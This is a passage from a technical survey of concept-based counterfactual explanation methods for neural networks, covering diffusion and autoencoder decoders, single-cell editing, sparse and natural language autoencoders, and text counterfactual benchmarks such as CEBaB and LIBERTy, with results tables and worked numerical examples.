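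In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025), the residual consists of the noise map and a second code for the picture's other characteristics, such as a person's identity. This code stays fixed at every denoising step. Rasal and colleagues acknowledge that their model is not identifiable, which can affect its counterfactuals.

### Guidance and its side effects

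Diffusion models tend to ignore their concept labels. The usual remedy, called guidance, also computes the predicted noise without labels, $n(\varnothing)$, and exaggerates the difference that the labels make:

$$n(\varnothing) + \omega\,\big[n(z) - n(\varnothing)\big]$$

With $\omega = 1$, this is the ordinary prediction. With a larger $\omega$, the requested concept becomes more visible, but the forward run no longer retraces the backward one. Rasal and colleagues measured both effects by adding or removing glasses on small CelebA portraits:

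| Residual | $\omega$ | Glasses as requested (F1, %) | Distance from unedited copy | Error with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise map | none | 94.1 | 0.119 | 0.034 |
| noise map | 2 | 99.1 | 0.171 | 0.130 |
| noise map and code | none | 93.3 | 0.077 | 0.007 |
| noise map and code | 2 | 96.9 | 0.096 | 0.130 |

The code keeps faces more similar but prevents some requested changes. Without guidance, it also makes the inverse nearly exact, but guidance removes that advantage. The drawback was clearer on handwritten digits. Without guidance, changing the digit worked in 96 percent of cases with the noise map alone but only 83 percent with the code, probably because the code still contained information about the old digit. Guidance raised both figures to almost 100 percent.

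For edits that need guidance, Rasal and colleagues can adjust the "no label" input at each step until the guided path returns the original picture. This improved backgrounds and hairstyles, but they have to fit the adjustment separately for each picture. In early trials, making people smile sometimes removed their hair or glasses. This had a different cause, so the researchers added labels for gender, lipstick, baldness and hats, which the decoder then kept constant.

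The approaches also differ in what an explanation costs:

| Decoder | How it obtains $w$ | What it tends to lose | Network passes per edited picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE | encoder | small or rare details | 2 |
| adversarial | encoder trained to invert the generator | likeness to the original | 2, plus 1 for the rebuilt copy |
| diffusion | denoising run backwards | likeness to the original, if guided | 1 per step backwards, 2 or more per step forwards if guided |

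Any of these decoders is fast enough for a local explanation that uses a few edits. But Shapley values can require thousands of decoded pictures, and a diffusion decoder with 100 steps would then need hundreds of thousands of network passes.

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that guidance also exaggerates every label in $z$, including those that should stay the same. When they used strong guidance to make a person smile, the face also looked older and gained glasses.

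Their solution gives each group of concepts its own strength:

$$n(\varnothing) + \sum_m \omega_m\,\big[n(z^{(m)}) - n(\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $z^{(m)}$ contains only the labels in group $m$. In most tests, one group contains the changed concept and everything downstream of it, and the other contains the rest. The method needs no extra training objective, but with two groups it takes three network passes per step instead of two.

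They measured how well a separate classifier detected each concept in the edited pictures, compared with edits at $\omega = 1$. When the edit was to smiling, the system of Rasal and colleagues raised detection of the smile by 12.9 points and of gender, which should not have changed, by 3.0. Using separate strengths raised smile detection by 13.1 points and lowered gender detection by 1.5. When they changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, detection of the other concepts rose by 0.6 points with separate strengths and by 10.7 with ordinary guidance. It rose by 9.0 and 5.7 points with two systems based on hierarchical autoencoders, which store the residual at several scales.

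These are among the strongest results for concept decoders on pictures, but the face images were only 64 by 64 pixels. Xia and colleagues also treat smiling, gender and youth as independent, and choose the strengths by trial. A stronger setting produces a broader smile, which may change the output of $h$ when an ordinary smile would not, so a probability of sufficiency depends partly on $\omega$.

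### Editing cells instead of pictures

*Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents scCBGM, a model for data on individual cells and one of the most developed examples outside images. The input $x$ lists the activity of thousands of genes in one cell. The concepts include the type of cell and the drug or signalling molecule it received, and the residual covers everything else. The task is to predict what an untreated cell would have looked like after treatment.

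The encoder compresses the cell into a code, which two small networks split into predicted concepts $\hat{z}$ and a residual $w$. Unlike a CVAE, scCBGM therefore doesn't need labels for a new cell. The decoder receives the concepts again at every layer, which makes them harder to ignore. To the two CVAE terms, Andersson and colleagues add a penalty for wrong concept predictions and another for any covariance between concepts and residual:

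$$\lambda_c\, L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_{cc}\, \big\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{z}, w) \big\rVert_F^2$$

The last penalty acts directly on leakage, but only on its linear part. Suppose $w$ is 1 for untreated cells, and 0 or 2 with equal probability for treated ones. The average is 1 in both groups, so the covariance between $w$ and treatment is zero, even though $w$ determines whether a cell was treated.

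Nobody can measure the same cell with and without treatment, so the researchers compare populations of cells. They give the model each cell's broad type, such as CD4 T cell, but not its subtype. They also withhold all treated cells of one subtype from training, edit untreated cells of that subtype, and compare the results with the real treated cells. The score is the distance between the edited cells and the real treated cells, divided by the distance between the real treated cells and the most similar population in the training data. A score below 1 means that the edited cells were closer to the real treated cells than that training population was.

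The table gives some of the results for blood cells treated with interferon, immune cells treated with other signalling molecules, and liver cells exposed to a toxin. A "flow" here is a separate generative model. It takes concepts and a residual as input when combined with scCBGM or the CVAE, but only the concepts when used alone.

| Cells | scCBGM | scCBGM with flow | CVAE | CVAE with flow | Flow alone |
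|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood: B cells | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.492 |
| blood: CD4 T cells | 0.169 | 0.156 | 1.374 | 1.080 | 0.487 |
| blood: NK cells | 1.167 | 0.084 | 0.706 | 0.567 | 0.082 |
| blood: CD14 monocytes | 1.309 | 1.171 | 6.446 | 5.930 | 0.394 |
| immune: CD4 T cells | 0.062 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.164 |
| immune: CD8 T cells | 0.295 | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.232 | 0.210 |
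| liver: periportal | 0.752 | 0.708 | 1.554 | 1.131 | 1.030 |

On the blood cells, three specialised editing methods (biolord, CINEMA-OT and scGen) scored above 1 for every group. An earlier concept bottleneck model without the new penalty and decoder did worse than scCBGM in every row of the table. However, scCBGM's advantage over a plain CVAE was large for blood and liver cells but small or absent for the other immune cells. For NK cells, adding the flow reduced the score from 1.167 to 0.084, so the autoencoder's decoder was losing much of what distinguishes these cells.

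Andersson and colleagues also simulated three datasets of 20,000 cells and 5,000 genes with known counterfactuals. scCBGM was more accurate than the earlier bottleneck model even when some concept labels were wrong, missing, duplicated or irrelevant, and the version with a flow was the most accurate of all. The researchers chose the settings of both bottleneck models by their accuracy on true counterfactuals in one of these datasets, but true counterfactuals are unavailable for real cells.

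The setting is favourable because experimenters decide which cells to treat, so the treatment label is reliable and treatment should be nearly independent of the residual, as the framework requires. The residual does depend on cell type, because a liver cell can't belong to a subtype of T cell. An edit that changed the cell type would therefore break the independence assumption, but the tests change only the treatment.

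The population scores also can't show whether each cell has the right counterfactual. If the model swapped its predictions for two cells of the same subtype, the treated population would look the same. Andersson and colleagues offer a proof that their predictions converge to the true average counterfactual for each cell. The proof assumes that concepts and residual are independent and that the model fits the data perfectly. From this they infer that the decoder must also be right for concept values the cell did not have. The decoders $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$ are a counterexample to this inference.

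Andersson and colleagues edit cells to study biology, not to explain a classifier. To use scCBGM as $\alpha$, an analyst would run a trained network $h$, such as one that predicts disease from gene activity, on the edited cells. Genes that the decoder reproduces poorly could then change $h$'s output, even if the edited population looks right overall.

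## Inverting to a hidden layer instead of the input

The learned decoders for pictures and cells lose details that $h$ may depend on. Many researchers avoid this problem by never building an input. As in TCAV, they split the network at a hidden layer $\ell$ into an early part $f_\ell$ and a late part $g_\ell$. They then write the activations as a sum of concept vectors plus an error:

$$f_\ell(x) = \sum_i z_i v_i + w$$

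Here $v_i$ is the vector for concept $i$, $z_i$ is how much of it the activations contain, and the residual $w$ is the part of the activations that the sum misses. To explain an output, we change one $z_i$, add everything up again with the old $w$, and run only $g_\ell$ on the result. This needs no image or text generator. If we change nothing, we get exactly the original output, because adding $w$ restores the original activations.

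The drawback, which TCAV shares, is that the edited activations may match no possible input. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the layer has two units, $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$. Let $g_\ell$ output 1 if both units exceed 0.5, and 0 otherwise. No input makes both units positive, so $h$ always outputs 0. But the input 2 gives the activations (2, 0), and raising the second unit to 1 gives (2, 1), for which $g_\ell$ outputs 1. We would conclude that the second unit can change the output, even though no input changes it.

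### Invertible Concept-based Explanations

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses such a sum to explain image classifiers without concept labels. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 computes 2,048 activations for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid over the picture. The paper's method, ICE, collects these activations from many pictures of one class and finds a small set of concept vectors by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). NMF minimises the total squared length of $w$ while keeping every $z_i$ and every entry of every $v_i$ non-negative. For a new picture, ICE keeps the vectors fixed and fits only the amounts $z_i$. Each cell has its own amounts, so ICE can highlight where in the picture a concept occurs. Users see each concept as a few highlighted example pictures and have to work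 out a name for it.

After this layer, a ResNet-50 only averages the activations over the grid and computes a weighted sum for each class. If bars denote averages over the grid, $\theta$ holds the weights for class $y$, and $b$ is a constant, then

$$h_y(x) = b + \sum_i \bar z_i\,(v_i \cdot \theta) + \bar w \cdot \theta$$

The importance of concept $i$ is $v_i \cdot \theta$, which is the same for every picture.

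In an invented layer with three activations, let $v_1 = (2, 1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1, 1)$, $\theta = (1, -1, 2)$ and $b = 0$. A picture has the average activations (4.1, 2.8, 1.2), which equal $2v_1 + v_2$ plus the residual (0.1, −0.2, 0.2). Both concepts have an importance of 1, so they contribute 2 and 1 to the score. The residual contributes 0.7, for a total of 3.7. The residual's squared length is only about a third of a percent of the activations' squared length, but the residual contributes 19 percent of the score.

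Zhang and colleagues therefore measure fidelity by the output. They drop $w$, run the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations, and compare the result $\hat h$ with $h$. One measure is the share of pictures that keep their predicted class. The other is the relative error of the class score:

$$\frac{\sum_x |h_y(x) - \hat h_y(x)|}{\sum_x |h_y(x)|}$$

Zhang and colleagues tested 5 to 50 concepts per class on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on 200 species of birds. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative amounts, gave the best fidelity. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. Clustering, which assigns each cell to a single concept, gave the worst fidelity. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percent for NMF and PCA. Where exact explanations matter, they suggest accepting this loss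 and using the model with rebuilt activations as the classifier. The explanation of its last step would then be exact, but it would still not show how $f_\ell$ arrives at the concepts.

A study with 157 participants also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five, each illustrated by example pictures. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

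| Network and pictures | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in every row, but significantly better than clustering only in the second. PCA had the best fidelity but the least recognisable concepts. In the first row, people who saw PCA concepts were right half as often as those who saw NMF concepts, yet they were equally confident. The study doesn't show whether either group could predict what the network would do with a changed picture.

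"Invertible" here describes only the step between activations and concepts. We can compute the activations from the concepts, approximately without the residual $w$ and exactly with it, and then compute the prediction, but we can't recover the picture. The residual can also contain traces of a concept. If a cell's activations point away from a concept, NMF can only set the concept's amount to 0, and the negative remainder stays in $w$. If we then add one unit of the concept and keep $w$ the same, ICE would encode the resulting activations as less than one unit.

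### Sparse autoencoders and their error

Sparse autoencoders apply the same sum to language models, with a much larger vocabulary. Their dictionary usually has several times as many vectors as the layer has activations, but only a few, such as 64, are active for any one token. As with other discovered vocabularies, someone has to name these vectors before they can serve as concepts.

Researchers who edit features often treat the error the same way the framework treats $w$. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes the error once on the original input and holds it fixed, so that the model's output stays the same until someone changes a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does the same for tasks that a language model learns from examples in its prompt. Switching off nine selected features cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while switching off nine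 others that were similarly active left it at 93.6 percent on average. Such an experiment can show that features matter even if the dictionary misses a lot, but it can't show what the missed part does.

The usual measure of what a dictionary misses, the share of variance left unexplained, can be very misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on ten language models. In most of them, a few extremely large activations put over 90 percent of the variance along a single direction. If $s$ is that direction's share of the variance, then

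$$\text{unexplained} = s \cdot \text{unexplained along it} + (1 - s) \cdot \text{unexplained elsewhere}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, $s$ is about 99.9 percent. The dictionary explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance in all other directions, where the model encodes most of what distinguishes one text from another. Across the models tested, standard dictionaries missed 12 to 33 percent of the variance in these other directions.

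The dominant direction also distorts the search for important features. Suppose the activations are (10, 0). A dictionary can build them from one feature along (1, 0), or from five units each of (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose second entries cancel. If we switch off (1, 1), we get (5, −5), and the −5 represents nothing in the text. This may change the output a lot, which makes the feature look important. Delisle and Tan found that most of the damage from switching off top-ranked features came from breaking cancellations like this one. On average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 recurred.

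Unexplained variance is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on the error. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that replacing activations with their reconstructions can make a model perform as if it had been trained with only 10 percent of the computing power. *ReSAE* (2026) describes dictionaries that explain less variance than standard ones but preserve the model's predictions better when they replace several layers at once. Across six dictionaries for one layer in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how well the separate effects of features predicted their joint effect. An analyst who edits features with $w$ fixed should therefore also report how the output changes when $w$ is dropped. A large change means the vocabulary is missing something that $h$ uses.

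### Natural language autoencoders

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic replaced the dictionary with plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first receives the activations for one token and writes a description $t$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, which serves as the decoder $\alpha_\ell$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training minimises

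$$E\,\lVert f_\ell(x) - \alpha_\ell(t) \rVert^2$$

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by another model, and later penalise the first copy for drifting from that style. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. After training, the descriptions recover 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations of three Claude models, and the rest stays in the residual.

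To test a description, one can edit it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", which gave a new description $t'$. They decoded both descriptions and added the difference to the original activations. Apart from a rescaling, this is the familiar edit with a fixed residual:

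$$f_\ell(x) + \alpha_\ell(t') - \alpha_\ell(t) = \alpha_\ell(t') + w$$

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activations with $\alpha_\ell(t')$ alone, which discards the residual $w$, didn't change the model's behaviour. The same replacement did work on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer already known to matter for planning rhymes, so the failure may be due to the choice of layer rather than the loss of $w$.

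The descriptions often contain false statements about the input, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions, and the rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows that a description identifies the activations, but not that it describes them truly. If the first copy wrote "King Jungjong" for every text about Korean history, the second could learn what this stood for and rebuild the activations well. Consistent with this objection, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, so some false claims carry information. But deleting true claims hurt even more, which suggests that truth and reconstruction are at least partly aligned.

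Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed twelve training runs on the model Qwen3-8B. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the period in which a book was written and the technique behind a mathematical answer. A description that only repeats the input would also allow good reconstruction. A short extra phase of training, which used another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones, made the descriptions more accurate. But this phase covered only claims that one can check against the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

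The test most relevant to contrastive explanations used questions that Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly after a misleading hint. A judge read the description and decided whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Neither longer training nor any change to the method clearly improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, even a perfect description of the activations would not replace changing the concept and running the network.

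### Reading a concept and writing it

Changing a concept in a hidden layer requires knowing which direction to push the activations in. The obvious choice is the direction that best detects the concept, but that is generally wrong. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, build on a simple model in which

$$f_\ell(x) = z\,v + \beta\,d$$

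Here $v$ is the writing direction, along which the network adds the concept, and $d$ is a distractor, whose amount $\beta$ is unrelated to the concept. To read $z$, we need a direction $r$ with $r \cdot d = 0$, which cancels the distractor, and $r \cdot v = 1$.

Let $v = (1, 0)$ and $d = (1, 1)$. The activations are then $(z + \beta, \beta)$, and the reading direction is $r = (1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number from the first leaves $z$. If we add $r$ to the activations, they become $(z + \beta + 1, \beta - 1)$, which raises the concept $z$ by 2 but also lowers the distractor $\beta$ by 1. Adding $v$ instead raises $z$ by 1 and leaves $\beta$ unchanged.

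TCAV pushes along the vector of a linear classifier, which is a reading direction. Its score for arched eyebrows could therefore partly reflect distractors. Once we can read $z$, we can estimate the writing direction from data:

$$\hat v = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_\ell(x), z\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

For a yes-or-no concept, this is the difference of means that ConEx uses. It is right only if $\beta$ is independent of $z$. Otherwise, the direction for gray hair may also include wrinkles.

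Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both reading and writing directions without labels. They find the reading directions by grouping similar activations, then estimate the matching writing directions. A further training term links both to the network's predictions by pairing activations whose concepts are uncertain with uncertain outputs. In synthetic tests with known directions, the method recovered the correct pairs. On real image networks, its concepts often scored substantially better on interpretability measures than those from PCA or NMF.

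The reading direction shows where in a picture a concept occurs, and the writing direction shows how the concept affects a class. Multiplying the two results gives a map of how much each part of the picture contributes to the output through that concept.

### CCW-Net: retraining the late part

The methods above leave the late part $g_\ell$ as it is, but *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces it. Its Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) keeps $f_\ell$ frozen and adds an encoder that turns its activations into one vector $z_j$ per labelled concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, shows whether the concept is present, and its direction shows in what form. A new output part $q$ computes the prediction from these vectors alone, so there is no residual.

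Training uses the usual penalties for wrong predictions and wrong concepts, and adds three "alignment" losses. Let $q(0)$ be the output when all vectors are zero, and let $\delta_j$ be the change in output when only $z_j$ is switched on. The losses are:

- **Necessity:** if concept $j$ is absent, replacing $z_j$ with a vector $\tilde z_j$ for the concept being present should not change the output. The loss is the squared change.
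- **Sufficiency:** the concepts that are present should produce the correct output $y$ by themselves, with the loss $\lVert q(0) + \sum_{j\ \text{present}} \delta_j - y \rVert^2$.
- **Independence:** the separate contributions should add up, with the loss $\lVert q(z) - q(0) - \sum_j \delta_j \rVert^2$.

An optional fourth loss stops a few of the concepts that are present from accounting for the whole effect. The vectors $\tilde z_j$ come from a normalizing flow, which learns how each concept's vectors are distributed for a given input and label. Flipping the label and sampling from the flow gives a counterfactual vector.

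The necessity loss is a strange choice for contrastive explanations. When an aircraft is diving, the loss trains the wrapper to ignore "climb" if we switch it on, but the natural answer to "what if it had been climbing?" is a different command. The loss also conflicts with independence, because if contributions add up, switching on a realistic "climb" vector should have the same effect during a dive as when the aircraft really climbs.

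To evaluate the wrapper, Rountree and colleagues measured how much of the concepts' effect on the output came from concepts labelled as present:

| Task | Concepts | With alignment losses | Without them | Earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| following another aircraft | 4 | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| driving a simulated car | 3 | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| classifying birds | 112 | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

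The earlier models predicted the concepts almost as accurately as CCW-Net, so accurate concepts do not guarantee that the output depends on the right ones. Similarly, when 10 percent of the aircraft training data had wrong labels, the share fell from 97.3 to 71.6 percent, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, not the three losses. For the car, the difference the losses made was within random variation. The bird result also follows partly from the design, because the test removes one concept at a time, and an absent concept already has a vector close to zero, so removing it can't change much.

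Rountree and colleagues make causal claims only about how concept vectors affect the wrapper's output. Their results don't show how a change in the input would affect the output, or why the original network $h$ behaves as it does. The wrapper can also differ noticeably from what it imitates. In the driving task, its squared error was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier concept model, although both could drive the car around the track.

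### Turning edited activations back into pictures

A person can't look at the changed input with any of these methods. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) adds this step with a pretrained diffusion model that generates images. It trains an add-on that feeds the generator the grid of activations from a classifier's last layer before averaging, so the generator also gets each activation's position. The generator draws a natural-looking picture that should produce the same activations. Many pictures can fit the same activations, as with the flow of Rombach and colleagues, so each random seed gives a different one.

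Neukirch and colleagues redrew 10,000 ImageNet pictures for each of three classifiers and ran each classifier on its redrawn pictures. Cosine similarity compares the activations of a redrawn picture with those of the original and is 1 if they point in the same direction.

| Classifier | Cosine similarity | Same top class | Original top class among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 63% | 87% |
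| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 94% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 95% |

For the two newer classifiers, the pictures matched the originals closely, even in colours and fine details. The ResNet-50 pictures had the right content and layout but often the wrong colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the classifiers' activations. A comparison across classifiers supports them, because ResNet-50's top class stayed the same more often for pictures made from SwinV2's activations (77 percent) than for those made from its own. The layout also matters a great deal, because the top class stayed the same in only 18 to 23 percent of cases when they averaged the activations over the grid first.

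These numbers are good for visualisation but poor for testing whether an edit changes the output, because redrawing a picture without any edit already changed the top class in 19 to 37 percent of cases. A fair test would again need to compare the edited picture with an unedited copy drawn from the same seed.

Neukirch and colleagues use such pairs to show what a discovered concept means. They reduce the concept to a quarter of its strength, generate both versions of the image from the same seed, and mark the pixels that differ, taking the median over five seeds. For photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue songbird, three concepts roughly corresponded to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves. Weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it, perhaps because strengthening produces larger activations than any in the training data.

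Some activations may match no input, and the diffusion model can hide this because it draws a plausible picture whatever activations it receives. Neukirch and colleagues say that reliable results would require a way to detect such cases. In an experiment that suggests one way to do this, they mixed the activations of two photographs, generated a picture from the mixture, and compared the new picture's activations with the mixture. The similarity was usually lowest for an equal mix, so averaging the activations of two pictures may not give the activations of any picture. The same comparison would work for an edited concept, although a poor match could also mean that a suitable picture exists but the diffusion model failed to draw it.

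## Changing a concept in text

The right changed version is harder to identify for a text than for a picture. Anyone can change a concept in a text by rewriting it, and the result is never blurred, but many wordings express the same concepts. Tokens are also discrete, so there is no small step from "friendly" towards "rude". The residual $w$ has to hold the style, the order of the sentences and every fact outside the concept vocabulary, and it has no natural coordinates. We can't compare two reviews position by position, as we can compare the backgrounds of two portraits pixel by pixel, because inserting one word shifts all the words after it.

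### One review, two editors

Suppose the vocabulary consists of food and service, and a guest writes, "The lobster was superb, and our waiter was so charming that we left a big tip." We want to change the service from good to bad and keep everything else fixed. One careful editor writes, "The lobster was superb, but our waiter was so rude that we left no tip." Another writes, "The lobster was superb, but it took an hour to arrive."

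Both versions praise the lobster and criticise the service, but they differ in what went wrong. The original contains no information about how the service would have been bad that evening, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. The two versions also treat the tip differently. The tip isn't in the vocabulary, so it belongs to the residual and should stay the same, but a big tip for a rude waiter makes little sense. The second version may also suggest that the lobster was cold, which would change what the text says about the food.

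The editors could also interpret the question in different ways. If the service had been bad, the guest might have written an angrier review and left out the lobster. Using that review would measure the total effect of bad service on the output of $h$, while changing only the words about the waiter comes closer to measuring the direct effect.

### CEBaB: edits written by people

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the first large benchmark of such edits. They asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit changed one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or "unknown", where "unknown" meant removing any opinion about the concept. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, and five workers labelled the concepts and star rating of each.

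In 99 percent of the edits, the majority label matched the requested change. For 176 pairs of edits with the same original and the same goal, readers' ratings of the two edits usually differed by one star or less. A one-star difference is still large, since changing the service from negative to positive raised readers' ratings by only 0.98 stars on average. The same change raised the ratings predicted by BERT, a language model trained on these reviews, by 1.42 stars, so service seems to affect BERT's ratings more than readers' ratings.

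For a review $x$ and its human edit $x'$, the reference effect is $h(x') - h(x)$, an individual version of CaCE. An explanation method has to predict this effect, written $e(x, z')$ here, without seeing the edit. Its error over $N$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathrm{dist}\big(h(x') - h(x),\; e(x, z')\big)$$

The output of $h$ is a list of five probabilities, one per star rating, so effects have a direction and a size. Suppose the true effect moves 0.6 of the probability from five stars to two, and a method predicts a move of 0.3. The cosine distance is 0 because the direction is right. The difference in length is 0.42, and so is the ordinary (L2) distance. Abraham and colleagues report all three distances, here for BERT:

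| Method | L2 | Cosine | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| average difference between groups | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

Approx, meant as a simple baseline, picks another real review with the desired concept values and compares the outputs of $h$ for the two reviews. Only S-Learner, a logistic regression that predicts the output of $h$ from the concept labels, clearly beat Approx on any measure. INLP and CausaLM remove a concept from the model's internal representation, so they can imitate a change to "unknown" but not one from good to bad. TCAV did no better than guessing the direction of the effect. The comparison puts TCAV and ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage,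 though, because Abraham and colleagues did not give these methods the value the concept would change to.

Later researchers used the human edits to develop new methods. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second network to imitate what $h$ would output for the edited text. *MCCE* (2024) leaves out one or two of the four concepts to test how explanations get worse when a concept is unobserved.

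### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can also edit the text. Like StarGAN, this decoder computes $\alpha(z', x)$, using the whole original text $x$ in place of the residual. The prompt specifies which concept to change.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, added causal assumptions to the prompt. They instructed the language model to hold confounders fixed, and the prompt could also mention concepts downstream of the change, which were allowed to vary. They compared this method with matching, which uses a similar real review instead of writing a new one. For their own version of matching, they trained an encoder to place each review close to ChatGPT's rewrites of it and far from rewrites that changed the wrong concept.

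The table gives their errors on CEBaB, averaged over the three distances and five sentiment models. The last column averages the estimated effect over ten rewrites or matches.

| Method | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
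| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly better, but matching was up to 1,000 times faster. Matching's error fell to 0.09 when Gat and colleagues added the human edits to its candidate reviews. The encoder can therefore identify a good counterfactual, but a collection of real reviews rarely contains one. A matched review usually differs from the original in its residual too, and averaging over several matches cancels some of these accidental differences.

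Another test used tweets, with the writer's age, gender and job as concepts. The error was 0.39 for ChatGPT and 0.59 for matching. But GPT-4 wrote the reference tweets, so this test partly measured how well two language models from the same company agree.

### Texts from a known causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate the texts themselves so that they know the true counterfactuals. They write down every equation in the causal model $M$ and draw the concepts from it. GPT-4o then writes a text of about 300 words from each list of concepts, a persona (a few facts about the writer) and a template for the text's structure. The persona and template serve as the residual $w$. GPT-4o always picks its most probable next token, which makes it a deterministic decoder $\alpha$.

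The three datasets are interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence; forum posts about symptoms, used to predict a disease; and personal statements, used to rate job applicants. Each has at least eight concepts, some of which affect others.

In the nurse interviews, for example, gender and race affect the department. The equation adds 0.5 for men, between 0 and 1.2 depending on race, 0.4 for everyone, and a noise term. It rounds the sum to 0 (family practice), 1 (intensive care), 2 (psychiatry) or 3 (emergency). If race adds nothing for a man and the noise is 0.8, his sum is 1.7, so he works in psychiatry. Under do(gender = female), with the same noise, the sum is 1.2, which means intensive care. GPT-4o then writes a new interview from the changed concepts, using the old persona and template.

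The benchmark tests whether a method correctly explains $h$, so it doesn't matter that these equations don't describe real nurses. Thirteen annotators rated the pairs' plausibility as counterfactuals at 4.44 out of 5 on average. They could find or infer 94 percent of the concept values in the texts, but only 85 percent in the personal statements, so no encoder could reliably recover all the concepts there.

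Toker and colleagues explained three models trained on these tasks and two general language models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The error is again the mean of the three distances. The "order" score measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes raises the probability of a class more. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|
| matching, encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
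| matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE, which erases a concept (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The method that won the CEBaB comparison did worse here than every kind of matching, and ranked effects no better than chance. Even the best method has a large error, and its average makes it look better than it is. Its encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the same label as $h$. The error was 0.16 when $h$ was also a DeBERTa model trained on the task, but 0.48 when $h$ was GPT-4o.

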